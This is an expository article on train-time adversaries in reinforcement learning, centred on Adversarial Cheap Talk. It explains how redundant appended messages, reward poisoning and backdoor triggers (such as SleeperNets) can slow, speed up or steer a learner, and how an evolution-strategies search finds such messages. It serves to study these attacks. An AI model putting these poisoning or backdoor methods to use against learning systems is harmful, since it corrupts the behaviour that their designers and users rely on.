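# Train-time adversaries that act through a learner's function approximation, and how they can steer its behaviour at test time

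## Learners, function approximation and the kinds of adversary

A train-time adversary controls part of what a machine-learning system, the learner, receives during training and uses that control to pursue its own objective. The learner usually stores what it learns in the parameters of a neural network. All inputs share those parameters, so an update made after one input also changes the learner's outputs on others. An adversary that chooses a few training inputs can therefore influence the learner's behaviour on inputs that the adversary did not choose.

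Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, studied this influence in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their adversary can only append extra numbers to what the learner observes. Even so, it can slow down learning, speed it up, or prepare the learner during training to be steered afterwards. Lu and colleagues call the learner the Victim, but they call an adversary that tries to raise the learner's reward an "ally". Such small additions matter because of how a learner stores what it knows, which a simple task can show.

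### Balancing a pole

A cart sits on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. At every time step the learner pushes the cart left or right, and an attempt (an episode) ends when the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track. Formally, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. Each state in this task consists of four numbers that give the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The actions are the two pushes. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

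A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the value Lu and colleagues use for this task, the return is about 9.6 if the pole falls after ten steps, about 63 if it falls after a hundred, and 100 if it never falls. The learner's goal is a policy with the highest expected return.

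The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The learner has to estimate these values, and a common method is to check each estimate against the next one. Suppose it estimates the value of a slightly tilted pole at 48.5. It pushes, and the pole comes upright, a state it values at 50. The step gave a reward of 1, so the tilted state now looks worth 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The old estimate was too low by 2, and this difference is the error, d. The learner multiplies d by a small step size, a, and adds the result to the old estimate. It uses only a fraction of the error because a single push may have been lucky.

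Lu and colleagues train their learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms for learners that train on data from their own current policy. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The learner runs its current policy for a while and records what happened. For each action, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than its value estimate had predicted. It then passes over the record several times, making actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO clips the objective to keep the policy from changing too much in response to one batch of data. With the usual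 setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.6. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. But the clip applies only to the states in the batch, so it does not directly limit how the same update changes the policy in states that the learner did not visit.

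### How one update reaches other states

The simplest way to store values is a table with one entry per state. This is awkward even for the pole, because its four numbers vary continuously. Dividing each into 20 bins gives 160,000 entries, and an entry holds no useful information until the learner visits it. A function approximator replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Learning in one state then carries over to others, which *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats as essential for problems with large state spaces.

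The linear case is easy to work out in full. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s and w for an equally long list of weights. The estimated value is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries, then add):

V(s) = w·φ(s)

To correct an error d at state s, the learner moves each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies:

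w_new = w + a·d·φ(s)

Now take any other state s' and compute its value with the new weights:

V_new(s') = w_new·φ(s') = w·φ(s') + a·d·φ(s)·φ(s')

The first term on the right is the old value of s'. The update on s has therefore changed the value at s' by

a·d·φ(s)·φ(s')

In the pole example, suppose the learner uses two features: a constant 1, and a steadiness score that runs from 2 (upright) to −2 (about to topple). With weights of 44 and 3, the upright pole, with features (1, 2), has a value of 50. The slightly tilted pole, (1, 1.5), has a value of 48.5, as before, and the toppling pole, (1, −2), has a value of 38. The learner then corrects the error of 2 at the tilted pole with step size 0.1. The inner product of the tilted pole's features with themselves is 3.25, so its value rises by 0.1 × 2 × 3.25 = 0.65. Their inner product with the upright pole's features is 4, so the upright pole's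 value rises by 0.8, more than the tilted pole's own value. Their inner product with the toppling pole's features is −2, so that pole's value drops by 0.4. Both of these values change even though the learner has not revisited the upright state and has never visited the toppling state.

A table is the special case in which every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all the others. The features of the three poles become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the weights are the stored values. The inner product of any two different states is zero, so the same error now moves the tilted pole's value from 48.5 to 48.7 and leaves the other two unchanged. Tabular learning is slow but safe because an update to one state doesn't affect the others. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out that with fewer weights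 than states, making one state's value more accurate always makes another's less accurate, even though the values of similar states may also improve.

Whether a given shift helps depends on the error at the receiving end. Lowering the toppling pole's 38 is an improvement if its true value is 30, and a setback if its true value is 40. Interference here means the setback: learning on some inputs that worsens the outputs on others. (Several of the works below use the word for influence in either direction.)

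A neural network has no fixed list of features, but the same formula holds approximately for small steps if the gradients at s and s' replace φ(s) and φ(s'). The gradient at an input is the list of numbers giving how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) uses this inner product of gradients to measure how far learning spreads. The gradients change during training, so which states influence each other depends on the training inputs, whereas in the linear case the designer fixes this in advance.

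Reinforcement learning is a hard setting for such a system, and *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* lists the usual reasons. Successive observations resemble one another, so the learner gets long runs of similar examples. The policy keeps changing, which changes the mix of states the learner sees. The targets also change, because they depend on the learner's own estimates (the 50 in the example above was also an estimate).

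How much an update on one state affects others varies with the training method. Bengio and colleagues trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update on one moment of play changed the loss on nearby moments. The effect was more than ten times smaller when the networks learned values from their own successive estimates than when they learned from fixed targets. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result, and also that value-based learners of this type ended up making updates much like those of a lookup table, whereas in networks trained by policy gradients an update on one state had a large effect on the policy at others. The learners in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* are trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, so they are probably in the more exposed group. A purely value-based learner might be harder for the same adversary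 to influence. This is a guess based on how the networks behave without an adversary.

### Kinds of adversary

In this literature, "attack" covers several different activities that are easily confused. Observing how the trained policy behaves on clean inputs helps distinguish them.

In a test-time attack, the adversary feeds misleading inputs to a policy that is fixed because training has ended. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) gives the example of someone adding faint noise to a self-driving car's camera image or disturbing its GPS signal, without changing the road itself. Research on these attacks usually lets the adversary change each observation by at most a small fixed amount. Such attacks can do severe damage, but as *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) stresses, they do not modify the policy. The problem therefore ends when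 the noise is removed.

Poisoning happens at train time and modifies the policy. Sometimes the adversary only wants the learner to do badly. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attacker who corrupts the rewards during training so that the learner settles on a policy that performs badly whether or not the attacker is still present.

An attacker can also use poisoning to force the learner into a policy chosen beforehand, as in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), where the attacker changes rewards or transitions. The target policy might be a poor one, but it might also balance the pole well while always drifting to the left end of the track, so poisoning does not always show up as a low score. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* notes that reward poisoning is related to reward shaping, in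 which a designer adjusts the rewards to make learning faster.

A backdoor is harder to find than either. During training, the adversary makes the learner's behaviour depend on a chosen input, the trigger, which it uses later to activate the backdoor. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) state in *SleeperNets* two goals that the adversary must meet together. The learner should take the adversary's chosen action with high probability when the trigger appears, and otherwise earn about as much reward as an honestly trained learner. The check above therefore finds nothing on clean inputs. The adversary must act both in training, to plant the backdoor, and at test time, to show the trigger, which may be why people confuse backdoors with ordinary test-time attacks. An ordinary test-time attacker looks for weaknesses that the learner happens to have, rather than planting one during training.

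Adversaries also differ in what they can reach. Lu and colleagues supply the first everyday case in the table below; the others are illustrations.

| What the adversary touches | What changes for the learner | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What it sees | A seller adds tags to items on which a recommender system trains |
| Rewards | What counts as success | Paid reviewers leave ratings that the system treats as customer satisfaction |
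| Transitions | What follows from an action | Someone keeps moving the shelves while a warehouse robot learns its routes |
| Actions | What it does, as opposed to what it chose | A tampered motor controller turns some "left" commands into "right" |
| Parameters | The policy itself | A supplier edits a model's weights before delivery |

The rows overlap. If a controller reverses some of the learner's pushes, the cart seems to the learner to respond differently, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) counts tampering with actions as a change to the transitions. Access can also be indirect. The adversary in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) controls a second agent in the same environment and affects the learner's rewards and transitions only through that agent's actions.

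Most of this access amounts to changing the task. An adversary who sets the rewards chooses what the learner is trained to do, so it is unsurprising that the learner ends up doing it. Altering observations can also change the task. Lu and colleagues point out that an adversary who can alter the whole screen in the video game Pong can hide the ball, which would make the game impossible to play. Backdoor research has mostly assumed extensive access too. All five attacks that Rathbun and colleagues compare need to alter both the learner's observations and its rewards.

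Far weaker positions are common in ordinary life. Anyone can tag their own content, an advertiser can rent a billboard that will appear in the background of driving footage, and a trader can place orders so far from the current price that they will hardly ever execute. None of them hides anything from the learner or changes what its actions lead to. Lu and colleagues formalise a minimal version of this position as the Cheap Talk MDP, in which the adversary can append messages to the observation, but the messages don't affect the transitions or rewards. The adversary still supplies some of the learner's features, and so contributes to every inner product that determines which other inputs an update affects.

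## An adversary that can only append messages

"Cheap talk" is the game theorists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. The receiver is free to ignore them. Lu and colleagues bring the idea into an MDP by adding a set of possible messages, M, and a function f that assigns one message to every state:

m = f(s)

In state s, the learner observes the pair (s, f(s)) instead of s alone. The rest of the task is unchanged. The next state still follows the probabilities P(s' | s, action) and the reward is still R(s, action), so neither depends on m. The adversary chooses f before training to serve its objective, J, and f stays fixed after that. In the pole task, f might output 1 when the cart is left of the centre and 0 otherwise, so the learner would receive five numbers at each step instead of four.

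Such a message is a redundant feature. It is a function of the rest of the observation, so it adds no information about the task.

### What the adversary cannot do

Lu and colleagues list the powers that their adversary lacks. Each missing power corresponds to a part of the definition.

| The adversary cannot | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hide part of the state | The message comes in addition to s, which the learner still receives whole |
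| Change what follows from an action | P depends only on the state and the action |
| Change the rewards | R depends only on the state and the action |
| Add randomness | f is a function, so a given state always brings the same message |
| Make the task change over time | f stays the same throughout training |
| See the learner's actions | The only input to f is the state |
| Read or edit the learner's parameters | They are not part of the state, and the only output of f is a message |

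The limits on actions and parameters are a little looser than they look. A cart moving fast to the left has probably been pushed left several times, so f can use its speed as evidence of past actions. The adversary also doesn't need to see a learner's parameters if it has watched many similar learners train, which is how Lu and colleagues find their f.

With these limits, the adversary cannot influence the learner by changing the task, so Lu and colleagues conclude that any effect must come from the learner's function approximation or its algorithm. They call the adversary's range of influence minimal. This is fair in that the adversary has no power over the task, but a weaker adversary is possible, such as one that must send the same message in every state. Lu and colleagues support their conclusion about the source of any effect with two propositions, one about learners that use a table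 and one about learners guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually.

### Why messages do not affect a table

If a tabular learner's table starts out the same for every message, the adversary's choice of f does not affect the learner's training (Proposition 1).

Q-learning, a standard tabular algorithm, makes a convenient example. Its table holds a number Q for each combination of observation and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The observation is now a pair, so each entry has the form Q(s, m, action). After each step the learner corrects one entry:

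Q(s, m, action) ← Q(s, m, action) + a·[r + γ·(best Q at s', m') − Q(s, m, action)]

Here a is the step size, r is the reward, m is f(s) and m' is f(s'). The condition on the starting table requires Q to have the same initial value for every message, given a state and action, though the values may differ from state to state.

To prove the proposition, compare two training runs, one with messages from f and the other with messages from some other function g. Let every chance event (an exploratory action, a random transition) turn out the same way in both. The claim is that at every step both learners are in the same state and that, for every state and action,

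Q_f(s, f(s), action) = Q_g(s, g(s), action)

In other words, the two learners use different rows of their tables but find the same numbers there.

The claim holds before the first step because the initial values do not depend on the message. Suppose it holds at some step. Both learners look up the current state, find equal values and choose the same action. Messages affect neither transitions nor rewards, so both learners get the same reward and arrive in the same next state. The values there are also equal, so both learners make the same correction to the entry for the state they just left and leave all other entries unchanged. The claim therefore holds at the next step, and by induction at every step. This is true however the chance events turn out, so every history of states, actions and rewards is exactly as likely under f as under g.

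For example, the pole task can be reduced to two states, tilted and upright. When the pole is tilted, a push to the right brings it upright and a push to the left leaves it tilted. When it is upright, a push to the right tilts it again. The reward is 1 if the pole is upright after the push and 0 otherwise. The step size is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Function f sends 0 for tilted and 1 for upright, and g does the reverse, so the two learners never use the same row. All entries for tilted start at 0 and all entries for upright start at 2.

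1. The pole is tilted. Both learners find 0 for either push, and the same coin toss sends both to the right. The pole comes upright and the reward is 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the entry for pushing right rises from 0 to 1.4. Under f this entry is in the row (tilted, 0), and under g in the row (tilted, 1).
2. The pole is upright. Both learners find 2 for either push, and the coin again picks right. The pole tilts and the reward is 0. The target is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the entry falls from 2 to 1.63 in both tables.
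3. The pole is tilted again. Both learners find 0 for left and 1.4 for right, and both push right.

The condition on the starting table matters here. Suppose the row (tilted, 1) had started with 3 for left and 1 for right. A learner that always takes the action with the highest entry would then push left under g. Each push would leave the pole tilted and lower the entry for left by 5%, so the learner would make 22 useless pushes before it first tried right. An adversary that knew about this row could choose g to cause this delay. In practice, designers often fill a new table with zeros, which satisfies the condition.

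The table also needs a separate entry for every state. The 160,000 bins mentioned earlier for the full pole task would not qualify, because the states in a bin share an entry, and f could split that entry in two by sending different messages within the bin. Finally, the proof assumes that f stays the same. If the adversary replaces f after training, even a tabular learner may read rows it has never trained.

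### Learners that are certain to find an optimal policy

By Proposition 2, any learner that provably converges to an optimal policy in every MDP also does so in a Cheap Talk MDP, whatever f is, and earns the same return as it would without messages.

The proof treats the Cheap Talk MDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, f(s)), where f(s) is the message appended to state s. Each state has exactly one message, so the pairs correspond one-to-one with the states, with the same transition probabilities and rewards. A policy that acts on states alone can copy any policy that acts on pairs by taking in s the actions that the other policy takes at (s, f(s)), with the same probabilities. A policy on pairs can likewise copy any policy on states by ignoring the message. Matching policies produce the same histories and returns, so the best achievable return is the same with and without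 messages. Since the task with messages is itself an MDP, the learner converges to a policy that achieves this return.

Q-learning has a guarantee of this kind in tasks with finitely many states and actions, if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If the learner with the badly filled table met these conditions, it would eventually learn to push right, although the adversary could still delay this.

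On their project page, Lu and colleagues state that the adversary cannot influence learners with such guarantees at all, which is more than Proposition 2 supports. The proposition describes where the learner ends up after unlimited training but doesn't bound how long that takes, and real training stops after a fixed number of steps. It also leaves open which optimal policy the learner reaches if there are several. For example, a learner can balance the pole near the left or right end of the track, and both policies earn the full return if the pole never drops.

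Neither proposition covers neural networks trained with PPO, because they are not tabular and nobody has proved that PPO as people normally run it finds an optimal policy. There are proofs for modified versions, however. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that a variant with overparametrised networks, which have far more parameters than the task seems to need, converges to an optimal policy. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) gives a similar result for a variant that keeps PPO's clipping, both for tables and for neural networks. Proposition 2 could apply to these variants if the proofs' assumptions still hold once the message is part of the input.

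The theory for something closer to ordinary PPO is less reassuring. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, describe its convergence as "widely open" and prove a more modest result. Suppose that the learner goes through C batches of experience and takes K steps on each, with a small enough step size a. In the simplest case, where the learner can compute its gradients exactly, the smallest squared gradient that it meets along the way is at most

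2Δ₀/(aCK) + a²(K − 1)(2K − 1)B/6

where Δ₀ is the gap between the starting policy's return and the best possible return, and B is a constant that depends on the task and the type of policy. More training shrinks the left-hand term. The right-hand term comes from reusing each batch, and it shrinks only if the steps get smaller. It is zero for K = 1 and already 3.5a²B for K = 4. Even a gradient of exactly zero would mean only that no small change improves the policy. The best policy has this property, but so does a mediocre policy whose close neighbours are all worse. An adversary could therefore leave a PPO learner stuck at such a policy without contradicting any of these results.

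### What a redundant feature can do

A few extreme choices of f help to show what the definition allows and why a message can matter although it carries no information.

A constant message contains no information about the state, yet it can change how an update at one state affects the values of others. In the linear example of the previous section, a constant message c adds c² to the inner product of any two states' features. Without a message, the update at the tilted pole (error 2, step size 0.1) lowered the toppling pole's value by 0.4. With c = 2, every value rises by an extra 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, so the toppling pole's value rises by 0.4 instead. With c = 10, the tilted pole's own value rises by 20.65, about ten times the error being corrected, and repeating such updates makes the estimates increasingly inaccurate. Designers usually keep inputs within a modest range, which prevents the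 extreme case. A message of zero adds nothing to any inner product, and Lu and colleagues use zeros as one of their comparisons.

The definition also allows f to repeat the state. In the linear example, this lists every feature twice, which doubles all the inner products and has the same effect as doubling the step size. The learner may improve faster if its steps were too small, or become unstable if they were already at the largest stable size.

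The adversary can be more selective by varying the message from state to state. Suppose f sends 2 for the tilted and toppling poles and 0 for the upright one. The same update then raises the upright pole's value by 0.8, as it did without messages, but the toppling pole's value rises by 0.4 instead of falling by 0.4. As before, this is interference if the toppling pole's value was already too high and helps if it was too low. The adversary has changed which states' updates affect each other's values, and in which direction, without telling the learner anything about either state.

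The most helpful-looking message names the best action in each state. This is also allowed, because the best action is a function of the state (if several are equally good, f can pick one). The learner isn't told what the message means, so it has to discover by trial and error that following it increases its reward. A neural network can learn this as a single rule that works in every state. A tabular learner gains nothing, by Proposition 1, because its table doesn't connect a message of "left" in one state with "left" in another. Lu and colleagues tested a closely related case, in which the message contains the action scores of a policy they had trained beforehand.

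Naming the action adds no information in the usual sense, because the state already determines it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that captures the difference it makes. They compare an encrypted text with its plain version. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the two contain the same information. For any real reader, the encrypted text is close to useless, and decrypting it makes the information usable. To measure this, fix a class V of predictors that the learner is able to use, and let Y be what it wants to predict from an input X. A predictor's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the outcome that occurred. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve without the input, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest it can achieve with it.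 The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose the correct push is right when the cart's side of the track matches the direction the pole leans, and left otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose also that the learner can only add up a weighted score from these two inputs. Neither input favours one push over the other, and no weighting of the two does better than guessing, so the usable information is 0 bits. If f appends the correct push, the same learner can predict it perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. The ordinary measure gives 1 bit in both cases. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a feature computed from the input creates no new information and can only make existing information easier to use.

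Redundant features help real learners too. In *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to predict the next observation in five simulated robot tasks. They gave the learner the raw observation plus 240 numbers computed by this network. With PPO, the best average return rose from 2,860 to 3,982 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and from 1,754 to 2,526 for a one-legged hopper, but only from 3,017 to 3,072 for a two-legged walker. A larger input was not enough by itself. In a test with a different algorithm, scores were much lower when they trained the feature network on reward alone, without the prediction task. Their features also kept improving during training, whereas an ally in a Cheap Talk MDP has less freedom because f is fixed from the start.

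Usable information is better at explaining how a message helps a learner than how it harms one. Xu and colleagues require that the predictors in V be free to ignore the input, and a network can ignore a message by setting the weights on it to zero. The best predictor with the message is therefore never worse on average than the best one without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for a single example, meaning the model would have done better without the input, but the average still cannot be negative. If a message makes a learner worse overall, training must have failed to find the good policy that is still available. The changed inner products are one possible cause of this failure.

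f must send the same message every time the same state occurs, so it cannot send pure noise. Without this restriction Proposition 1 would be false. If the adversary picked one of ten messages at random at every step, a tabular learner would have ten rows for each state, each with about a tenth of the visits, and would learn far more slowly. Proposition 2 would still hold if the noise were independent of everything else, since the learner could still learn the right action in each row. The restriction limits the adversary much less when the learner is a neural network and the states are continuous, because f can still be a fixed but scrambled code. The pole hardly ever returns to exactly the same four numbers, so a function that jumps wildly between neighbouring states would look random to the learner.

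### Does such a channel exist outside the laboratory?

Critics can object that nobody would let an adversary add an input to a learner they care about, because a designer who knows that an input is useless would leave it out.

Lu and colleagues reply that such inputs already occur, in cases like the tags, billboards and far-off trading orders described earlier. The trading orders nearly fit the definition, but a tag fits only if customers do not see it, because a tag that changes what people click on also changes the rewards. The definition also lets f depend on the whole state. The adversary in the pole task sees all four numbers, while a company that rents a billboard cannot see how fast a car is going and can only vary its message from place to place. Real adversaries may therefore have more influence over the task than the definition allows, and know less about the state.

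Their other reply, based on experiments, is that an adversary may not need an extra input, because the observation may already contain numbers the learner can do without. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, repeating this many times. In the pole task, this procedure cut off the cart's position and speed entirely, and learners that received only the pole's angle and angular speed could still be trained successfully. In a simulated walking task, 11 of the 22 inputs were enough for full performance.

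Lu and colleagues then let the adversary add its numbers to existing features of the observation instead of appending new ones. In the pole task, perturbing features that the learner does not need worked about as well as appending messages. This is stronger evidence that the threat is realistic than the everyday examples are, because the designer has not opened any new channel.

The experiment relaxes the definition slightly. The adversary can hide part of the state, because the cart's true position may not be recoverable from the perturbed one. The position is also not quite irrelevant, since an episode ends when the cart runs off the track. But hiding the position is unlikely to explain the result, because the learners in Vischer and colleagues' experiment managed without it.

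The result also weakens the objection that a designer would leave out useless inputs, because the designer would have to know which ones are useless. Vischer and colleagues remark that control tasks like this one have no obviously uninformative inputs at first sight. Even though this task has only four inputs, they identified the two unnecessary ones by repeatedly training and pruning the network.

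## How the adversary's messages are found

Lu and colleagues use a neural network for f and start it with random parameters. They train learners with its messages, score each completed training run, and use the scores to improve f. They call this search Adversarial Cheap Talk (ACT). It requires no theory of how a message affects a learner, only these scores.

### A training run inside a search

ACT consists of two nested loops. The inner loop is an ordinary PPO training run, in which a learner starts with random weights and receives messages from a fixed f. At the end of the run, the adversary computes its objective J, which can be the negative of the learner's return if the aim is to harm the learner, or the return itself if the aim is to help it. To steer the learner after training, the adversary searches jointly for f and a second message function to use at test time.

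The outer loop changes the parameters of f only between runs. Each run starts with a new learner, so f has to work on learners of this kind in general, not just on one set of starting weights.

Following a gradient is the usual way to improve a neural network such as f, but here it would require tracing the effect of f's parameters through every update of the learner's training. A slightly different message early on changes the policy, which changes the data for the next update, and so on. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that gradients through long stretches of learning can explode because the learning process amplifies small disturbances. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by using evolution strategies, which need only the scores.

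### One update by hand

Evolution strategies try several slightly altered versions of f and move its parameters towards the versions that scored well. Write u for the list of f's parameters. The method draws N random perturbations e₁, …, e_N, each a list as long as u, and trains learners with the parameters u + σeᵢ, where σ sets how far the altered versions are from u. If Jᵢ is the score of version i and J̄ is the average score, the update is

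u_new = u + (b/(Nσ))·[(J₁ − J̄)e₁ + … + (J_N − J̄)e_N]

where b is a step size. A version that scored above average pulls the parameters towards itself, and one that scored below average pushes them away.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that f has two parameters in the pole task, and the message is u₁ times the cart's position plus u₂ times the pole's angle. The current parameters are (0.5, −0.2), σ is 0.1 and b is 0.001. The adversary wants a low return, so each score is minus the return.

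| Perturbation | Parameters tried | Learner's return | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) | 60 | −60 | 15 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.4, −0.1) | 90 | −90 | −15 |
| (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.3) | 75 | −75 | 0 |

The sum in the brackets is 15 × (1, 0) − 15 × (−1, 1) + 0 × (0, −1) = (30, −15). Dividing by Nσ = 0.3 gives (100, −50), and multiplying by b gives a change of (0.1, −0.05), so the new parameters are (0.6, −0.25). An ally with the same three results would reverse the signs of the scores and move to (0.4, −0.15).

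In practice, the search needs a very large number of training runs, not just three. If the learner in the top row had happened to start with better weights and reached a return of 80 instead of 60, the first parameter would have risen by only 0.03, even though the messages were the same. A real message function also has many more than two parameters, and each perturbation tests only one direction.

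For the pole task, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 PPO learners in about 2 hours on four V100 GPUs. That is about 1,165 learners per second, so many must have trained in parallel. The search for messages that steer a trained learner took 20 hours in Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target.

Eight processor-hours is little computation for an attack, but the pole task takes about as little computation to learn as any. If a single training run took one processor-hour, the same number of runs would take one processor over 950 years. A more efficient search might need fewer runs, but the adversary would still have to complete many training runs to influence one.

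### What the claim of minimal access leaves out

During the attack, the adversary only sends messages and never sees the learner's parameters. But to prepare by searching as Lu and colleagues did, it needs a simulator of the task, the learner's training algorithm and network design, the reward function, and enough computing power for millions of rehearsals.

This objection is more serious for some targets than for others. For the pole task, the simulator and PPO are both public, and many people train with standard settings. The seller who tags items on a shopping site would have a much harder time rehearsing, because that requires the site's training code and a realistic model of its customers. Someone with access to those could probably do more harm by other means. An outside supplier of simulators or training software is a more plausible adversary, because it already has most of what the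 search needs. The effort of the search also matters less if many people train similar learners, since the adversary can use one message function against all of them. In the *Submission Appendix* on their project page, Lu and colleagues plot training curves for ten learners that all faced the same trained adversary.

Those ten learners differ in their random seeds. A tougher test would be to find f by rehearsing with one algorithm or network design, then use it on a learner with another. The *Submission Appendix* includes a plot of preliminary results on the pole task with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It is unclear from the caption whether Lu and colleagues ran a new search with DQN learners or reused messages found with PPO. If they ran a new search, the plot shows only that the method can be applied to another algorithm. A limited search found no later test of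 transfer, so it is unknown how closely the rehearsals have to match the real learner.

A different train-time attack gives some reason to think that a rough match can be enough. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker controls an agent that the learner plays against during training, and this agent rewards the learner for the actions the attacker wants to plant. The attacker prepares the agent against a stand-in policy that need not match the learner's real one. It also trains a detector to infer the learner's last action from changes in the game, so it does not need direct access to the learner's training. This evidence may not carry over to ACT, because the agent in *Fox in the Henhouse* can affect how much reward the learner earns, and most learners respond to reward in broadly similar ways. ACT depends on the details of how a particular kind of network generalises, which may vary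 more from one learner to another.

### An adversary that adapts during training

The rehearsals are needed because an adversary that learns alongside the learner is less effective. Lu and colleagues compare ACT with Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which updates the adversary while the learner is still training. The RARL adversary can keep changing what it sends in a given state, which the definition of a Cheap Talk MDP forbids. Despite this extra freedom, it does worse than ACT because the learner comes to ignore the channel.

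A likely explanation is that the two adversaries solve different problems. An online adversary looks for messages that hurt the learner's current policy. These messages can only do damage while the policy depends on them, and the damage pushes the learner to reduce its weights on the message. When the adversary then changes its messages, what the learner learned from the old ones also becomes unreliable. ACT scores a message function by the outcome of the whole run. A function that hurts the learner for a few updates and then loses its influence scores poorly, so the search favours messages that the learner keeps using.

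### Influencing how another agent learns

ACT applies the idea of opponent shaping, which Lu, Willi, Letcher and Foerster had all worked on before. Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns, usually in a game that both agents play. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one common version, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 4 and the other player scores 0. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, and two ordinary learners usually end up defecting all the time.

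An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy as though the other player's policy were fixed. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent also takes account of the other player's next update. Suppose the agent chooses how much to reward a learner, x, and the learner chooses how much to cooperate, y. The agent's payoff is 4y − x² and the learner's payoff is xy. If y were fixed, the agent's best choice would be x = 0. But the learner's payoff rises by x for each unit of y, so with a step size of 0.5 its next update raises y by 0.5x. An agent that anticipates this maximises

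4(y + 0.5x) − x² = 4y + 2x − x²

and chooses x = 1.

This calculation covers only one update. Over two updates, the total payoff is 8y + 6x − 2x², and the best constant choice is x = 1.5. LOLA therefore undervalues influence that builds up slowly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists this among LOLA's limitations, along with its need to know the other player's learning rule and its reliance on noisy higher-order derivatives.

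Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, removes the one-step limit by using nested loops. In each trial, the shaper, the agent trying to influence the learner, plays many episodes against a learner that updates after each one. The shaper's parameters change only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all the episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, compared two ways of running the outer loop. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a sequence of moves, M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode with evolution strategies and 7.42 with reinforcement learning. They concluded that only evolutionary methods worked in such long games, which supports Lu and colleagues' choice of an evolutionary method for ACT.

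The closest relative of ACT is the Good Shepherd, a simplified M-FOS in which the shaper has no memory and stays fixed for a whole trial. Khan and colleagues argue that this is a weakness in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a learner can work out how to beat any fixed strategy other than random play. Their method, SHAPER, keeps a memory from one episode to the next, so it can respond as the learner changes. In a similar guessing game, SHAPER won 0.14 per episode, while the Good Shepherd broke even. ACT's message function is also fixed, but it isn't vulnerable in the same way, because the learner earns more by doing its task better and gains nothing from outguessing the messages.

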